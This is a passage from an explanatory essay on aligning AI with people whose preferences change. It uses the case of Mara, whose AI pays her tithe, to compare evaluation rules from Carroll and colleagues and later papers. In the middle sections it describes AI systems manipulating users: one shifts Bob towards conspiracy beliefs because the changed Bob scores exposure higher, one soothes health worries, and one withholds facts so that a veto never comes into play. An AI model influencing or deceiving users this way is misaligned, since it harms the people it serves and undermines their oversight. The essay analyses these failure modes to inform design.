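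A limit on distance applies to good changes as well as bad ones. If a year of conversations led Ines towards the evening classes, that would count towards the limit as much as a change of the same size caused by a swindler. Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention works for preventing manipulation, but not for cases where a person's existing course already reflects harm such as discrimination.

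A designer could instead run the deliberation several times, change the order in which Mara meets books and people, and act only where the runs agree. This catches verdicts that depend on the order. If each run has a 20% chance of answering a yes-or-no question wrongly and the errors are independent, three runs will all be wrong only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if something common to all the runs causes the error, they will all be wrong 20% of the time, and their agreement will make the answer look more reliable than it is. For example, the altruist's novel might well convert her whether she read it first or last. The rule also gives no guidance when the runs disagree. Because the tithe is due every month, the designer must supply a default, which will then decide the hardest cases.

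Finally, the actual Mara could have a veto, a personal version of Yudkowsky's Last Judge. This protects her even if every earlier stage has gone wrong, but it fails when her present judgment is at fault. The man who believes he is James Bond would veto the doctor, and Ines would veto the classes. A veto also works only on proposals that reach her. If the AI never mentioned the theft, she would have nothing to refuse, so her veto isn't much use unless she has some of the facts. And she wanted the system partly because she often can't review what it does.

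Combining the rules helps because they fail in different cases, but each added rule makes it more likely that the AI will do nothing. A veto must also belong to a particular person at a particular time, and that person may change.

### Whose evaluation counts when the person changes

Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her some fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to ask whether the assistant should obey the earlier or the later Alice. They add that the assistant may have caused the change. If its training rewarded her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat vegetables.

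Computer scientists usually describe a system's task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for a policy, meaning a way of choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total. The reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues let it change. They add the person's cognitive state, written θ, which includes her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one θ to another. The total is then:

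total reward = the sum, over all steps, of the score that R_θ gives to that step

The mathematics doesn't settle which θ should do the scoring.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each further exposure at +100. Suppose doing nothing scores zero and the system maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time. Two exposures total 0 and three total +100, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead will convert him. Bob as he is now would want never to see such material, even if he became a believer, while the believer would want always to see it, even if he stopped believing. They call a problem like this normatively ambiguous because no policy is best according to every self the person could become.

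They also prove a more general result for problems with two sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. If the changed person would be easier to please on average, by more than some margin, a system that adds up scores as they come in will choose to change her, provided it plans far enough ahead. Planning less far ahead doesn't solve the problem, because some influence raises the score at once and does its damage later. Clickbait, for instance, pleases a reader for a moment and then leaves him disillusioned with everything the system recommends.

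Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose evaluation counts, and find a fault in each.

| Rule | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end, for the whole period | The AI gains by anything that leaves her approving |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Her early views may be locked in, or their pursuit may lead her into a life she hates |
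| Natural shifts | Those of the selves she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on that course, and may still push her off it |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the AI must not alter the course of her preferences | Often only inaction is left |
| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | The AI ignores later costs, as with clickbait |
| Privileged | That of one self chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and pursuing that self's goals may still turn her into someone else |
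| ParetoUD | Those of every self she could become | One dissenting self may leave only inaction |

The initial rule, which judges everything by the starting self, can lead an AI to influence people against their later wishes, even though it looks like a way to prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. An AI following the initial rule will encourage him to become one. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the AI keeps him at it because the original Derek would have approved.

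ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It permits a policy only if every self the person could reach would rate it at least as highly as having the AI do nothing. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. It resembles the unanimity rule for ranking lives and is just as easy to block. For Bob, it permits only doing nothing.

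The initial rule would keep Mara's tithe going whatever she came to think. The final rule would let the AI talk her out of her faith and then count her gratitude in its favour. ParetoUD would probably continue the tithe, but only because she would have paid it herself if there had been no AI. Someone has to decide what counts as the AI doing nothing, which isn't obvious when it already pays her bills.

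The same numbers can also fit a different case. Suppose the −100 is a child's opinion of her first piano lessons and the +100 is her opinion of later ones. The structure matches Bob's, but most people would now favour the influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure alone may not be enough to identify the right rule, so a designer has to judge which influence is legitimate. The altruist's novel raised the same problem.

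They list CEV under the privileged rule because it follows what one idealized evaluation would favour. To keep the analysis simple, they consider only selves the person could actually reach, and they acknowledge that these may not include the selves people aspire to. The Mara with twenty years of reading fits this model better than a fully informed Mara. Their reward functions also can't directly express a wish about being changed, such as Mara's wish not to be talked out of her faith. The wishes of Rosati's calm self are mostly of this kind.

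Carroll and colleagues are somewhat hopeful because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, usually in ways everyone finds acceptable, without first having a theory of optimal help. But they think designers face a hard trade-off between a system that helps only where none of a person's selves could object, and so often does nothing, and a system that embodies somebody's view of which influence is acceptable.

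Later work mostly tries to soften that choice. Kanwal and Tran reject ParetoUD as too likely to recommend inaction. Besides the limit on distance, they propose that a system should not set a person's passing wants against her goals, her sense of who she is and her values. She should endorse what happened when she looks back, factual errors behind her preferences should not grow, and the system should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. The requirement of later endorsement has the same weakness as the final rule, since a successful manipulator leaves people pleased, so the other limits must provide most of the protection. The requirement about errors covers facts and excludes moral disagreements. That works for the theft, but much less clearly for the existence of God, which both Mara and the people who have left her faith would call a question of fact. Kanwal and Tran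 leave the thresholds and the measures of distance open, and they do not test their framework with experiments.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) models a population whose personal assistants both learn and influence their values. At each step, the assistant's estimate of a user's values moves part of the way towards her current values, and her values move part of the way towards the estimate. Suppose a user's values have shifted by 10 units while the estimate has stayed at 0. If the assistant learns at a rate of 0.1 and pulls at a strength of 0.5, then after one step the estimate is at 1 and her values are back at 5, ignoring other influences in the model, such as her neighbours. In the paper's analysis and simulations, a strong, unchanging pull could trap people in values that no longer suited their circumstances, and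 a more adaptive assistant reduced the risk. People may not notice the trap, because in the model they keep using an assistant as long as it agrees with them, even if their values and its estimate are both out of date.

This is a useful warning about anchoring an AI to Mara's values on the day she writes her instructions. But the model rates values by how well they fit a changing social environment. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no prescriptive ethical claims, and Mara would have good reason to insist on that limit, since a faith can be out of step with its times without being mistaken. They also report the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a person whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of her past, present and expected future values. The devout Mara's values would then still count, but they could be outweighed. However, somebody would have to set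 the weights, and the AI's conduct would affect which future values she could expect.

*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) applies the question to groups, whose preferences an AI might shift by changing enough individuals or by influencing who belongs to the group. It also notes that the model of Carroll and colleagues resembles reward machines, an existing way to write reward functions that depend on past events. This similarity may help engineers build such systems, but they would still have to decide whose evaluation to use.

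### Mara at five levels

Suppose the designer offers Mara five settings, each adding more idealization to the one before. For each setting, he estimates the risk that a verdict is mistaken, meaning that acting on it would be bad for her. He also estimates the risk that it is disowned, meaning that Mara, calm and told the reasons, would deny that it represents her. All the figures are invented.

| Setting | What it adds | Chance of a mistaken verdict | Chance of a disowned verdict | Cost with equal weights | Cost if disowning counts double |
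|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As she is | Nothing | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Informed | The kinds of fact she asked for | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| A thoughtful year | Vivid acquaintance, witnesses and a year to think | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Twenty years | Long study and remembered lives outside the faith | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Remade | A larger mind and edited desires | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 1.04 |

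With equal weights, the cost is the sum of the two chances, and the thoughtful year comes out best at 0.16. If Mara minds a disowned verdict twice as much as a mistaken one, the informed setting is best at 0.21. Writing w for the weight on disowning:

cost = chance of a mistaken verdict + w × chance of a disowned verdict

The remade self is best for Mara only if w is below 0.05, which means that disowning counts for less than a twentieth as much as a mistake. The thoughtful year is best from there up to about 1.3, and the informed setting is best from about 1.3 to about 8.3. Above that, Mara does best to leave herself as she is.

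These thresholds depend on a substantive assumption about the shape of the figures, namely that mistakes fall steeply at first and then hardly at all, while disowning rises fastest once the setting starts to change who is judging. That seems a fair guess for the tithe. But for the man with the thirty-year feud, a few facts might remove the largest mistake of his life, and he might disown the verdict at first. Someone who thinks that people's worst errors concern what they care about most would expect mistakes to keep falling through the last row.

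The best setting may also differ by task. Facts are probably enough for answering letters. Kanwal and Tran think the requirements on a system should grow with its influence, which suggests more caution about the tithe than about the letters. Arbital advises against making CEV the goal of a project's first very advanced AI, partly because even phrases like "know more" are complicated and depend on values. It recommends an AI with a limited task instead.

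Somebody must also choose w. The designer could set it, or ask Mara as she is, or ask Mara as she would be after idealization, and each option has the same difficulty it had for choosing the procedure. Mara as she is will probably pick a high number, while the idealized Mara, who has already given up whatever the devout Mara would have defended, will probably pick a low one.

Several people would reject the whole exercise. On the constitutive use, the 0.04 in the last row should be 0 if that row describes Mara's fully informed self, and whether Mara disowns the verdict affects only how to tell her about it. Rosati, by contrast, would object that making fewer mistakes can't give authority to an advisor whose wishes mean nothing to Mara, so Rosati would exclude the disowned verdicts instead of weighing them. Murphy would say that many of the 40% of verdicts counted as mistakes in the first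 row aren't mistakes about Mara's good unless they frustrate other things she actually wants. And anyone who doubts that all values fit on one scale will doubt that being wrong can be traded off against being replaced at a fixed rate.

Mara may be one of the doubters. She has promised a tenth of her income to God. If the AI stopped the payments on the advice of an idealized self who no longer believed in God, she would say it had broken her promise, and she might not accept that a smaller chance of error elsewhere made up for that.
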